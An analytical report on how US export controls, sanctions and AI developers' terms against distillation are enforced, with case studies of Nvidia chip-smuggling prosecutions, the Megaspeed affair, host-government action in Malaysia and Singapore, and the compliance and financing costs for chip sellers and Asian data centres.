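A company in Copenhagen sells contract-management software to 3,000 businesses and sends all their prompts to Claude through one account. Anthropic allows this because customers may build Claude into their products. But customers may not resell plain access without approval, so a product that only forwards messages to Claude is less clearly allowed.

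EU sanctions bind a Danish company directly. US sanctions mostly don't cover its purely foreign business, but it can violate them by causing an American supplier to serve a blocked person. No general US law requires it to collect identity documents from its users. If it also rented out chips abroad, the remote access rule would apply separately to that business.

The software company's contract with Anthropic requires much more. The company may not give anyone access that violates Anthropic's supported regions policy or help anyone distil the model, and it is responsible for all activity under its account. If it takes the ownership rule seriously, it has to find out who owns each of its 3,000 customers. Most are probably Danish firms that raise no concern, but the company has to ask all of them to learn which ones need a closer look.

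The larger danger is that one of the 3,000 customers uses the product to harvest Claude's answers. Anthropic would see suspicious traffic from the software company's account and may suspend the whole account, cutting off the other 2,999. OpenAI's agreement offers some protection, because OpenAI can ask the company to suspend the individual user first. Both developers let a software company attach an anonymous identifier for each user to its requests. A company that does this and limits how much each customer can send is more likely to lose only the customer at fault.

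The software company must also defend Anthropic against third-party claims that arise from its users' breaches of the Usage Policy, and the 12-month cap doesn't apply to that duty. It will probably put the same duty in its contracts with customers. But if the customer at fault is a five-person firm that can't pay, the software company bears the cost.

### A bank that trains a small internal model

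Banks often want a small, cheap model for one narrow job. For example, a bank might use a large model to label 20,000 customer complaints by subject, then train its own small model on the labels and run it in-house.

The bank has to follow data-protection law when it sends the complaints out, but no US law specifically forbids the training. Whether the training is allowed therefore depends on the contract, because a customer can own an answer and still have agreed to limits on its use.

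The bank is safe with OpenAI because the bank's complaint sorter classifies data and stays inside the bank. It is probably safe with Google, since a complaint sorter doesn't compete with Gemini. It needs permission from Anthropic first. A foreign bank that goes ahead without asking Anthropic would also meet the broad definition of an attacker in H.R. 8283 if the bill becomes law.

Small changes to the project can alter the answer. If the model drafts replies to the complaints, OpenAI's exception for classifiers no longer covers it. The bank would then have to argue that an internal drafting tool doesn't compete with OpenAI, even though the tool will lead the bank to buy fewer answers from OpenAI. The exception also lapses if the bank shares its complaint sorter with another bank, although the sorter might still not count as competing with OpenAI.

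The bank can avoid the problem by customising a model through the developer's own training service, which both OpenAI and Anthropic allow. It then normally has to keep running the model on that service, so it gives up much of the saving. It can also use an open-weight model for the labelling. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly permits distillation, so a cautious bank could choose a Chinese model because it has fewer restrictions than an American one.

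### If the government listed a Chinese laboratory

A bank that made this choice would have to consider the laboratory's legal status. The effect on American companies depends heavily on whether BIS puts the laboratory on the Entity List or the President blocks its property under IEEPA. The table assumes the Entity List entry covers everything subject to the EAR, as entries usually do.

| What an American company does | After an Entity List designation | After blocking sanctions |
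|---|---|---|
| Runs open weights it has already downloaded | Allowed | Probably allowed, but untested |
| Publishes an improvement for anyone to download | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Pays the laboratory a share of revenue | Allowed in itself | Forbidden |
| Sends its own unpublished source code to the laboratory's paid service | Needs a licence | Forbidden |
| Gives the laboratory private software to make its model run faster | Needs a licence | Forbidden |

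The situation in the fourth row could catch many software firms by surprise. A programmer who pastes company code into a chatbot on Moonshot's servers is sending software to Moonshot. The EAR usually allows this without a licence today, but would require one if Moonshot were listed. The programmer could still use the same model on a server in Ohio.

Just Security expects an Entity List designation to create substantial screening work for US cloud providers, API intermediaries and model platforms that do business with a listed laboratory or its affiliates. They would have to search their customer lists for these entities and check what each one receives. Their engineers would also need to know which conversations with the laboratory's staff count as exports.

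Blocking sanctions would affect payments, hosting and licences as well. A cloud company that owed Moonshot a share of its revenue would have to freeze the money and report it to the Treasury. A platform where developers publish models would have to close Moonshot's account, because hosting is a service to Moonshot. Copies of Moonshot's models that other users had posted could perhaps stay up.

Firms already running the laboratory's open weights would face uncertainty. They don't need to contact the laboratory to use a downloaded file, but some open-weight licences create continuing duties. Moonshot's licence for its Kimi K2 model, for example, requires very large commercial users to display the model's name. The Treasury could argue that a blocked laboratory still has an interest in such a licence.

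The firms can reasonably reply that IEEPA doesn't let the President regulate trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they halted restrictions on TikTok. Published weights might qualify too, though no court seems to have ruled on this. The exemption would be a much weaker defence for a firm that pays the laboratory for custom training or technical support.

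Even a firm that could legally keep using the model would lose support and future versions from the laboratory, and its customers might ask it to replace the model. Replacing a model usually means rewriting prompts and repeating tests, which could take weeks for a product that handles insurance claims. Just Security recommends wind-down periods and general licences, which are standing permissions for certain dealings, to limit this disruption. A general licence for weights published before the sanctions would solve much of the problem with little downside, because the government can't recall those files anyway.

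### Listings and procurement bans so far

As of early December 2026, neither BIS nor the Treasury appears to have listed Moonshot, DeepSeek or MiniMax over distillation. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported the accusation against Moonshot in July, but the accusation has not changed what an American company may lawfully do with Moonshot's models.

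Zhipu was already on the Entity List for other reasons, but in late 2025 the American chip company Cerebras was still selling access to one of Zhipu's open-weight models. The listing restricted what Americans could send to Zhipu, but not their use of model weights that Zhipu had published.

Government buyers have gone further, mostly against DeepSeek. In early 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia banned its app from state government devices, and several federal agencies did the same. These bans were mainly about data going to servers in China, so they often don't cover a DeepSeek model that runs on an American server.

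The Pentagon's ban is broader. The defence authorisation act that became law in December 2025 requires the department to keep its systems free of AI from DeepSeek, its parent High-Flyer and certain other developers in adversary countries. It also restricts contractors' use of that AI in their Pentagon work. The No Adversarial AI Act, a June 2025 bill, would extend a ban to federal agencies generally, but Congress doesn't appear to have enacted it.

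Contractors may find compliance difficult because a company that buys a coding assistant doesn't necessarily know which model it uses. The assistant's maker may have started from Chinese open weights without saying so. The contractor has to ask its software suppliers and get the answer in writing. A small supplier that never sells directly to the government can therefore end up documenting its model's origin because one of its customers is a contractor.

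### False suspensions and identity checks

Checks meant to catch customers who break the rules also burden honest customers. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity with a government-issued document before using some of its newest models. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Some developers objected to giving identity papers to the outside firm that ran the check. OpenAI said that a small minority of developers deliberately broke its rules, and that the checks would reduce misuse while keeping advanced models available to everyone else.

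A wrongful suspension is much worse for a business than an identity check, and even a fairly accurate detector can lead to many wrongful suspensions. Suppose a developer has 300,000 business accounts, 300 of which belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the honest accounts will flag 270 distillers and about 300 honest businesses. If the developer suspended every flagged account without investigating, more than half of the suspensions would be mistakes.

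Anthropic may suspend a customer when it "reasonably believes" that the customer or one of its users is breaking the rules. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice and restore service, but accepts no liability for the customer's losses. A European customer that disagrees must spend up to 45 days trying to settle before going to arbitration in Dublin, and most businesses would have switched suppliers long before the arbitrator ruled.

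Large buyers can negotiate better terms, but a small software company normally has to accept the standard ones. In the version of its agreement for US government agencies, OpenAI gave up its right to suspend the service merely because a customer has broken the agreement. It can suspend an agency only to comply with the law or deal with a security emergency, and only for as long as reasonably necessary.

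Anthropic's policy partly addresses the complaint. The company says that triggering an automatic block doesn't by itself mean a customer has done anything wrong. It can warn or slow down customers before suspending them, and its verification programmes let legitimate security and life-science researchers get adjusted safeguards. Developers can also point out that distillation campaigns move quickly. If Anthropic had to give 30 days' notice before every suspension, a distiller could finish collecting its data in that time.

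That is a good reason to suspend accounts quickly, but it doesn't justify making the customer bear all the losses from a mistaken suspension. A developer could suspend an account at once and still promise human review within a day and compensation if the suspension was wrong. Until developers offer this, a business that depends on one model needs a second one ready. EU law already requires banks and insurers to plan for losing a technology supplier that supports an important function, so an insurer that relies on Claude for its claims work may have to pay to test a replacement.

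## How enforcement is organised

When Anthropic bans a distiller, the company itself finds the violation, judges it and imposes the penalty, sometimes within two hours. The US government divides that work among several bodies for export controls, and a case can take a year or more.

### Who does what

| Body | Task | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|
| BIS licensing staff | Decide applications with the State, Defense and Energy departments | Refusing a licence |
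| BIS export enforcement | Investigates violations and inspects buyers abroad | Fines and bans on exporting |
| End-User Review Committee | Decides who goes on the Entity List | A licence requirement for one company |
| Justice Department | Prosecutes crimes | Prison and forfeiture |
| Customs and Homeland Security | Inspect cargo and investigate smuggling | Seizing goods |
| Treasury | Runs sanctions and collects banks' reports of suspicious payments | Freezing property |
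| Congressional committees | Hold hearings, write laws and set budgets | Subpoenas and new legislation |

The End-User Review Committee has members from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. A majority can add a company to the Entity List if the committee has reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the company is acting against US security or foreign policy interests. The company gets no hearing before it is listed. Removal takes a unanimous vote, so any one department can keep a company on the list.

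Agents of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can make arrests, but only the Justice Department can prosecute. BIS can bring civil cases itself, and in an emergency it can issue a temporary denial order, which bars someone from dealing in US exports for up to 180 days at a time. BIS lists these orders among the measures it may use against foreigners who help others evade the November 2026 rule.

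Congress can embarrass an exporter and press BIS to act, but it can't punish the exporter. The Senate Banking Committee, which oversees BIS, questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in early December 2026. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party welcomed the November rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

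### Penalties and voluntary disclosure

A wilful violation of the export control statute carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Prosecutors often add smuggling, which carries up to 10 years, or conspiracy to defraud the United States, which carries up to five. The maximum civil fine is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For AI servers, twice the transaction value is nearly always greater. BIS can also ban a violator from exporting, which could hurt a server maker more than a fine.

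BIS sets lower fines for companies that report their own violations. Suppose a distributor carelessly ships $10 million of servers to a forbidden buyer. If it discloses this and BIS doesn't consider the case egregious, BIS starts calculating the fine from at most $5 million. If BIS finds out about the same case some other way, the starting figure can be up to $10 million. For an egregious case that the distributor hid, it can be the legal maximum of $20 million. Since 2024, BIS's guidelines have also treated deliberately not disclosing a significant violation as a reason for a higher fine.

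The Justice Department has a separate policy for possible crimes. A company that reports to its prosecutors, cooperates and fixes the problem can generally expect to avoid prosecution, but reporting only to BIS doesn't qualify. A company that suspects one of its managers of smuggling therefore has to consider reporting to both agencies before it knows much about what happened.

These incentives work on companies with a business to protect. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to a Chinese foundry. No chip designer or server maker appears to have paid a comparable penalty over diverted AI chips. A front company with no assets has little reason to confess, since its owners can close it.

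### Staff and money

Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal year 2025 and about $235 million for 2026. That money pays for licensing and rule-writing as well as enforcement, across every kind of controlled product. The agency had between 500 and 600 staff in 2025, with about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. One officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS has since asked for more.

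Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, compares the sums in four federal smuggling cases with the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In the largest case, prosecutors say smugglers moved at least $510 million of servers to China in about three weeks, more than twice BIS's entire 2026 budget.

A larger budget would help most with checks abroad. The November rule gives BIS many more licence applications to review and data centres to monitor, and it applies mainly in places where BIS has hardly any staff.

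### Operation Gatekeeper, from warning sign to charge

The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, who owned Hao Global, a company near Houston, had already pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

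According to court documents described by The Wire China, a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid the same sum to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit of less than 3 per cent on a $55.6 million order for 300 Nvidia baseboards, which hold eight chips each. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, beginning with 32 baseboards.

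Lenovo could see that a little-known Texas company wanted 2,400 highly sought-after chips, but not necessarily where the deposit came from. Hsu's bank could track the money in and out of his account, but may not have understood the hardware involved. More than $50 million from China eventually reached Hsu and his company. CyberScoop reports that Chinese sources paid him through accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore.

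In February 2025 BIS investigators seized a shipment of baseboards in Atlanta because its paperwork misdescribed the goods. Federal agents also visited a New Jersey warehouse that, according to CyberScoop, was managed by the company of Fanyue Gong, a New York businessman. An undercover agent watched workers there stick labels from a fake company, SANDKYAN, over Nvidia's. One worker told investigators that Gong had sent the instructions in an encrypted group chat and that the workers were paid in cash.

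Prosecutors also accuse Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, of helping to organise inspections of the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics firm. After federal authorities detained some of the goods, he allegedly discussed what story to tell to get them back. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* against him dates the conspiracy from November 2023.

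Hsu pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. Agents arrested Yuan on 28 November and Gong on 3 December, and both men have pleaded not guilty. About ten months passed between the Atlanta seizure and the public charges. The government also seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, less than a third of the value of the chips covered by Hsu's plea.

President Trump cleared H200 sales to China on the day the department announced the case, as Axios' *DOJ* (2025) noted. Hsu's exports remained illegal because he had no licence. But the President was now willing to sell a chip that prosecutors were describing as a grave danger, and defence lawyers will probably mention this at sentencing in similar cases.

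### The servers linked to Super Micro

The biggest case began in March 2026. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice president of an American server maker; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The department didn't name the company, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirmed that the charges concerned people associated with it and that it was not a defendant.

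Prosecutors say the three men got a company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and to pose as the final user. A logistics firm repacked many of the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The $510 million figure covers only late April to mid-May 2025.

The alleged deception of the inspectors is the most useful part of the case for anyone designing controls. Super Micro's compliance team audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025. According to the indictment, the real servers were already in China, and the defendants had filled the warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas, some of which they later used for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker loosening serial number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the replicas.

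Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). On 8 December the court unsealed a new indictment that added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses him of using his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and for customers in China. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The announcement names Shao, Liaw and Chang as defendants but not Sun. Liaw is awaiting trial, and Shao and Chang are fugitives.

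### Who has been charged

Prosecutors brought several smaller cases in the same period. In August 2025 they charged two people who ran a California company, ALX Solutions. That November agents arrested four men over hundreds of Nvidia chips that allegedly went from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand to China (Gerut, 2025, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*). A second case involving Super Micro servers followed within two weeks of the first. In October 2026 agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice accuses him of shipping servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) reports that the servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork.

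| Case | Goods, as alleged | People charged | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars of chips | 2 | Charged |
| Alabama route, November 2025 | Hundreds of chips | 4 | Arrested |
| Gatekeeper, December 2025 | At least $160 million | 3, plus Hao Global | Hsu and Hao Global guilty; two not guilty pleas |
| Super Micro servers, March and December 2026 | $2.5 billion ordered, part of it diverted | 4 | One awaiting trial, two fugitives |
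| Thai route, March 2026 | Servers with Nvidia chips | 3 | Indicted |
| Los Angeles area, October 2026 | Over $300 million | 1 | Arrested |

Prosecutors charged 17 people and one company in these cases. Two of the people worked for a server maker. Most of the others owned or ran smaller businesses, such as resellers, IT service firms and alleged front companies. The rest were brokers or other alleged members of the smuggling networks. Prosecutors did not charge any chip designer, data centre operator or model developer, or any server manufacturer as a company.

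The larger companies may also have done wrong, but prosecutors need proof of wilfulness for a criminal case, and they find it more easily in a group chat about relabelling boxes than in the files of a manufacturer whose compliance team approved a sale. In the Super Micro case, the indictment treats the company's compliance team as a target of the deception, even though one of the alleged deceivers sat on the company's board.

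Nvidia says its own checks work. It told CRN that the buyers in the Thai case tried several times to get chips from the company but never succeeded (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials nevertheless saw gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. Both can be true, because a designer may turn away a suspicious buyer that then gets the same chips from a server maker. Huang told the Senate committee that diversion probably came from his "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*), but Megaspeed was much closer to Nvidia than that.

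### Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Alibaba

Megaspeed started in 2023 and won Nvidia's approval as a partner within four days, according to *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Free Malaysia Today. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, but Nvidia later put it on a do-not-ship list.

The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor belonging to the Malaysian group YTL, according to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. The newspaper also linked Alibaba to a laboratory with military ties, and Alibaba rejected the account as "groundless", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*.

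Reuters then reviewed internal Megaspeed records, which show about $13.3 billion of deals in 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that this total combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions. The total could count the same servers more than once, so it isn't the value of the chips Megaspeed received. The records include agreements to supply Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, with computing through 2028. Apex's deposits came to $3.6 billion, according to *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia says its policy is to comply.

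If the chips stayed in Johor and Alibaba only accessed them remotely, the arrangement may have been lawful before November 2026. BIS disputes this where a supplier sent chips "for" a Chinese company. Deposits of billions of dollars would support its argument, because an ordinary cloud customer doesn't pay that much before the servers arrive. But the records can't establish what the server sellers knew.

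The December indictment concerns the physical shipment of servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. According to Oreskovic, it appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling. The announcement includes no charges against Megaspeed, Speedmatrix or Alibaba. The Entity List committee has acted against the first two, but not against Alibaba itself. In November BIS listed seven companies, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and Apex.

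US officials had suspicions about Megaspeed long before its listing. The Business Times has reported that US agents and Singaporean officials carried out a check on the company in June 2025, some 17 months earlier.

### How host governments come in

BIS agents have no police powers in Johor or Singapore, so they need the host government's consent to visit a warehouse and its help to search one. The November rule's threat to punish countries that tolerate evasion therefore puts pressure on governments as well as companies.

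Malaysia has a lot to lose, having attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). By mid-November, before BIS had published the rule, banking executives were saying that about half of all financing deals for new data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

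Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship high-performance AI chips of US origin. In November 2026 its trade ministry began working with customs to find out whether chips imported by Speedmatrix had left the country, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Later that month the government's investment agency decided to advise every data centre operator in writing not to host, lease space to or serve the seven listed companies.

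The letter is advice, so an operator that ignores it doesn't break Malaysian law. It also goes beyond what the US listing clearly requires. The listing restricts the supply of US goods and technology to Speedmatrix, but doesn't plainly forbid a Malaysian landlord to rent it a room. An operator that wants bank loans and future chip deliveries will probably follow the advice anyway. The ministry also had to clarify that only two of the seven companies, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, were Malaysian and that an Indonesian Megaspeed unit had no data centre business in Malaysia.

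In February 2025 Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines. A minister said the servers were worth about $390 million and had gone on to Malaysia. The fraud charge lets Singapore punish someone for deceiving Dell or Super Micro without having to enforce another country's export controls. It also makes suppliers' questionnaires more useful, because a buyer who answers falsely can go to prison. Singapore has also detained Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, according to Oreskovic.

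Host governments have their own interests, however. Malaysia wants to show Washington that it is vigilant, but it also wants the data centres to stay open. If customs found that thousands of chips had gone to China, the discovery could lead to the penalties the investigation was meant to avoid. BIS could reduce that problem by promising not to punish countries for violations they find and report themselves, as it already does to some extent for companies.

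### Private enforcement against distillation

Developers do nearly all the enforcement against distillation. US officials have so far mostly made accusations, and the sanctions in H.R. 8283, the anti-distillation bill, are still only proposed.

Developers can act faster than prosecutors and on much less proof. Prosecutors have to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt that Liaw knew what he was doing, while Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief that a customer broke its terms. The penalties developers can impose are also much lighter. Liaw could spend the rest of his life in prison, while a distiller that loses an account can open another the same day.

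Closing accounts alone therefore achieves little, but the technical safeguards may be having some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu missed its November target for releasing its GLM-5.5 model, partly because of better defences against distillation. Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing could stretch the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more.

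Both claims come from unnamed people, and the one about safeguards apparently comes from a single person. Large models are often late for other reasons, and Zhipu released a smaller one, GLM-5.4, that month. Still, if the account is right, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed a Chinese competitor within months of introducing their new safeguards, without having to prove anything in court.

Enforcement by developers is fast but less fair, because the developer is the alleged victim and also investigates and decides the case. A government agency would not gain sales from the outcome, but it would still depend on the developers' logs.

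### What anyone can verify about remote use

Smuggling leaves physical evidence, such as a missing server or a false label, but a company can use chips remotely without moving them. An inspector in Johor could therefore find every chip in place and still not know whether a company in Hangzhou was using them.

The replicas in the Super Micro case show that even counting servers requires some care, because reading serial numbers off boxes verifies only the labels. It would be better for inspectors to pick machines at random, switch them on and have each chip prove its identity with a secret key, if the chip has one. A hollow replica would fail when switched on. This check costs little compared with the value of the servers, though the inspector needs someone on site who knows how to run them.

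To find out who uses a working chip, investigators have to combine several parties' records:

| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Its direct buyers and requests for support | Who rents the chips later |
| Building owner | Deliveries, visitors and electricity use | Its tenant's customers |
| Cloud operator | Contracts, payments, logins and how many chips each customer gets | The purpose of the computing, and users behind a reseller |
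| Bank | Who paid whom | What the payment bought |
| BIS | What licence holders report and what inspectors find | Rentals that nobody reports |

Electricity use is a poor guide to whether a customer has reached the threshold in the November rule. A customer reaches it with 758 H100s, which fit in about 95 servers and draw roughly a megawatt at full load. That is 2 per cent of the total in a 50-megawatt data centre. The building owner couldn't tell from the meter whether a tenant had reached the threshold or whether the customer was Chinese.

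The cloud operator has the best evidence, because it has to track which chips it assigns to each customer and bill them for it. An auditor could compare its allocation and billing records with bank statements, which are harder for a dishonest operator to falsify than its own logs. If an operator claimed to rent only 600 H100s to a Beijing developer but received enough money for 2,000, the auditor would want an explanation.

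Much of what the public knows about Megaspeed came from company and financial records. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) followed the connection through subsidiaries, and Reuters found the deposits in internal records. Tax authorities and bank regulators in Singapore and Malaysia can demand such records. BIS can demand them from US companies, but it mostly has to offer foreign operators licences in return for access.

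Resellers make this harder. The operator may know only that a Singaporean firm rents the chips, and that firm may rent them to another. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found Chinese-owned companies in the United States leasing or selling advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Checking the first buyer, which had an American address, would have revealed little about who ended up using the chips.

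BIS will learn more when existing operators apply for licences before the February 2027 deadline, since they have to describe their large Chinese customers. It could make regular audits of billing records a condition of each licence, which would give it reliable information about the operators that apply. For information about operators that don't apply, it will depend on tips from competitors, banks, former employees and journalists.

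## Who pays, and who is best placed to comply

Companies have published much more about the sales they lose to export controls than about what they spend to comply. No company or agency seems to have published the total cost of the ownership searches, legal advice and staff time that customer checks require. The largest recorded costs come from chips that a company couldn't sell and from data centres that may not get their chips or keep their tenants.

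### Chip sellers

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed for that market. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for supplies it had already agreed to buy, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter (Nvidia, 2025). Its purchase commitments partly protected its suppliers, so Nvidia bore much of the loss.

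Washington began issuing licences that summer, but Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China in the following quarter. Nvidia recovered $180 million by selling some of the stock elsewhere, and eventually earned about $60 million under the licences.

In August 2025 the Trump administration also announced that it would take 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from licensed H20 sales, which would be $9 million on sales of $60 million. For the H200 it asked for 25 per cent, and in January 2026 it imposed this as a tariff on certain chips that pass through the United States on their way to other countries. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports, and chips made in Taiwan count as imports because they have to go through an American testing laboratory before they can go to China. When Nvidia reported on the H200 programme in early 2026, it had earned nothing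 from it.

These losses look small beside Nvidia's growth. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice that of a year earlier. The whole H20 charge equals about three and a half days of that revenue. Nvidia's forecast for that quarter assumed no revenue from data centre computing sales to China, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes the same assumption for the next quarter.

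Nvidia may still be losing very large sales in China, but nobody can measure them. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can usually sell the chips it can't sell in China to other buyers. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had designed it only for China and then lost that market at short notice. The chip industry has long complained about this kind of surprise. In its comments on earlier chip controls, SIA (2024) asked BIS to take account of the harm from "regulatory complexity, uncertainty, and burden".

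The November 2026 rule has also interrupted deliveries. According to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026), Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments. The suspension probably costs these partners more than it costs Nvidia, because they have buildings ready but no chips to rent out.

### Data centres and their lenders

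Some Asian data centres that expected Chinese tenants are now looking for American ones. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports that the hourly rent for an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. At the lower price, an operator with 1,000 B300s in constant use would lose about $4.6 million a year in revenue.

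The rule can explain only part of the fall, because prices started to drop in October and BIS didn't publish the rule until mid-November. Even after the fall, the price was 58 per cent higher than a year earlier. The figures also come from a single start-up, Liquid Compute, which is building an exchange for computing capacity and benefits from attention to the market. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) gives evidence against a general glut, reporting that new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. In Shenzhen, a server with these chips costs up to $3.4 million on the grey market. Spare capacity abroad and high prices in China would both be expected if the rule is separating the two markets, but one month of data can't establish that it is.

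Financing may turn out to be the bigger problem. 方 (2026), in *美晶片禁令衝擊亞洲數據中心 花旗與大華銀行嚴審放貸*, explains that banks lend to these projects largely on the strength of future rental income and the hardware itself. If the chips can't arrive or the main tenant can't use them, the bank loses both kinds of security. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report, and The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) describe these deals:

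| Borrower | Loan | Project | Reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | Up to $6.6 billion | Partly for Malaysian sites with clients including ByteDance | Sale of shares in the loan to other lenders delayed |
| Zankore | Up to $3.1 billion | Cloud computing in Indonesia | Sale to other lenders stalled, no money drawn |
| PaleBlueDot | About $600 million | South Korean site for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network | Lenders asking whether it needs a licence |
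| Digital Halo | $372 million | Malaysian site serving Alibaba | At least one bank declined |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Thai site expected to serve Tencent | A private credit fund stepped back |

The Zankore loan was in trouble before the rule, having missed its end-of-October target for bringing in other lenders (Faisal, 2026, *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls*). Nvidia had agreed to buy any computing that Zankore couldn't sell, up to 100 megawatts for six years, but Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny* (2026) says the terms weren't final. The South Korean, Digital Halo and GMI cases fit the rule better, because the lenders in each appear to be concerned about a particular Chinese tenant.

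Lenders are also passing the risk to borrowers. According to Dina (2026), *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*, Citigroup and JPMorgan added terms to the Bridge loan that make Bridge responsible for following US chip rules. The terms could let the banks declare a default if Bridge breaks those rules. Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told Reuters that lenders may want to see a US licence before they release money for chips. He expects operators to ask customers to identify who will use the computing power, report changes of ownership and help with licence applications.

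Delay can cost much more than any of this paperwork. An operator that has borrowed $300 million at 8 per cent pays $24 million a year in interest, so waiting 90 days for a licence costs it about $6 million. Purush adds that an operator still has to pay for reserved power and construction work if it loses its main customer.

Borrowers in Asia and the Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December 2026, up 45 per cent from 2025. Bankers told Reuters they were more cautious but not retreating. The total is weak evidence of the rule's effect, since the rule had been in force for only two of those 48 weeks.

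How far the losses spread depends on how many of the region's data centres serve Chinese companies. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32 per cent of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has known Chinese owners or tenants, and that the figure would be 63 per cent if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. For Malaysia alone, analysts' estimates run from 30 to 45 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres* (2026). Many data centres do ordinary computing without advanced AI chips, and the industry as a whole should suffer less, according to The Star's *Malaysia's broader data centre industry less exposed to US AI chip curbs* (2026).

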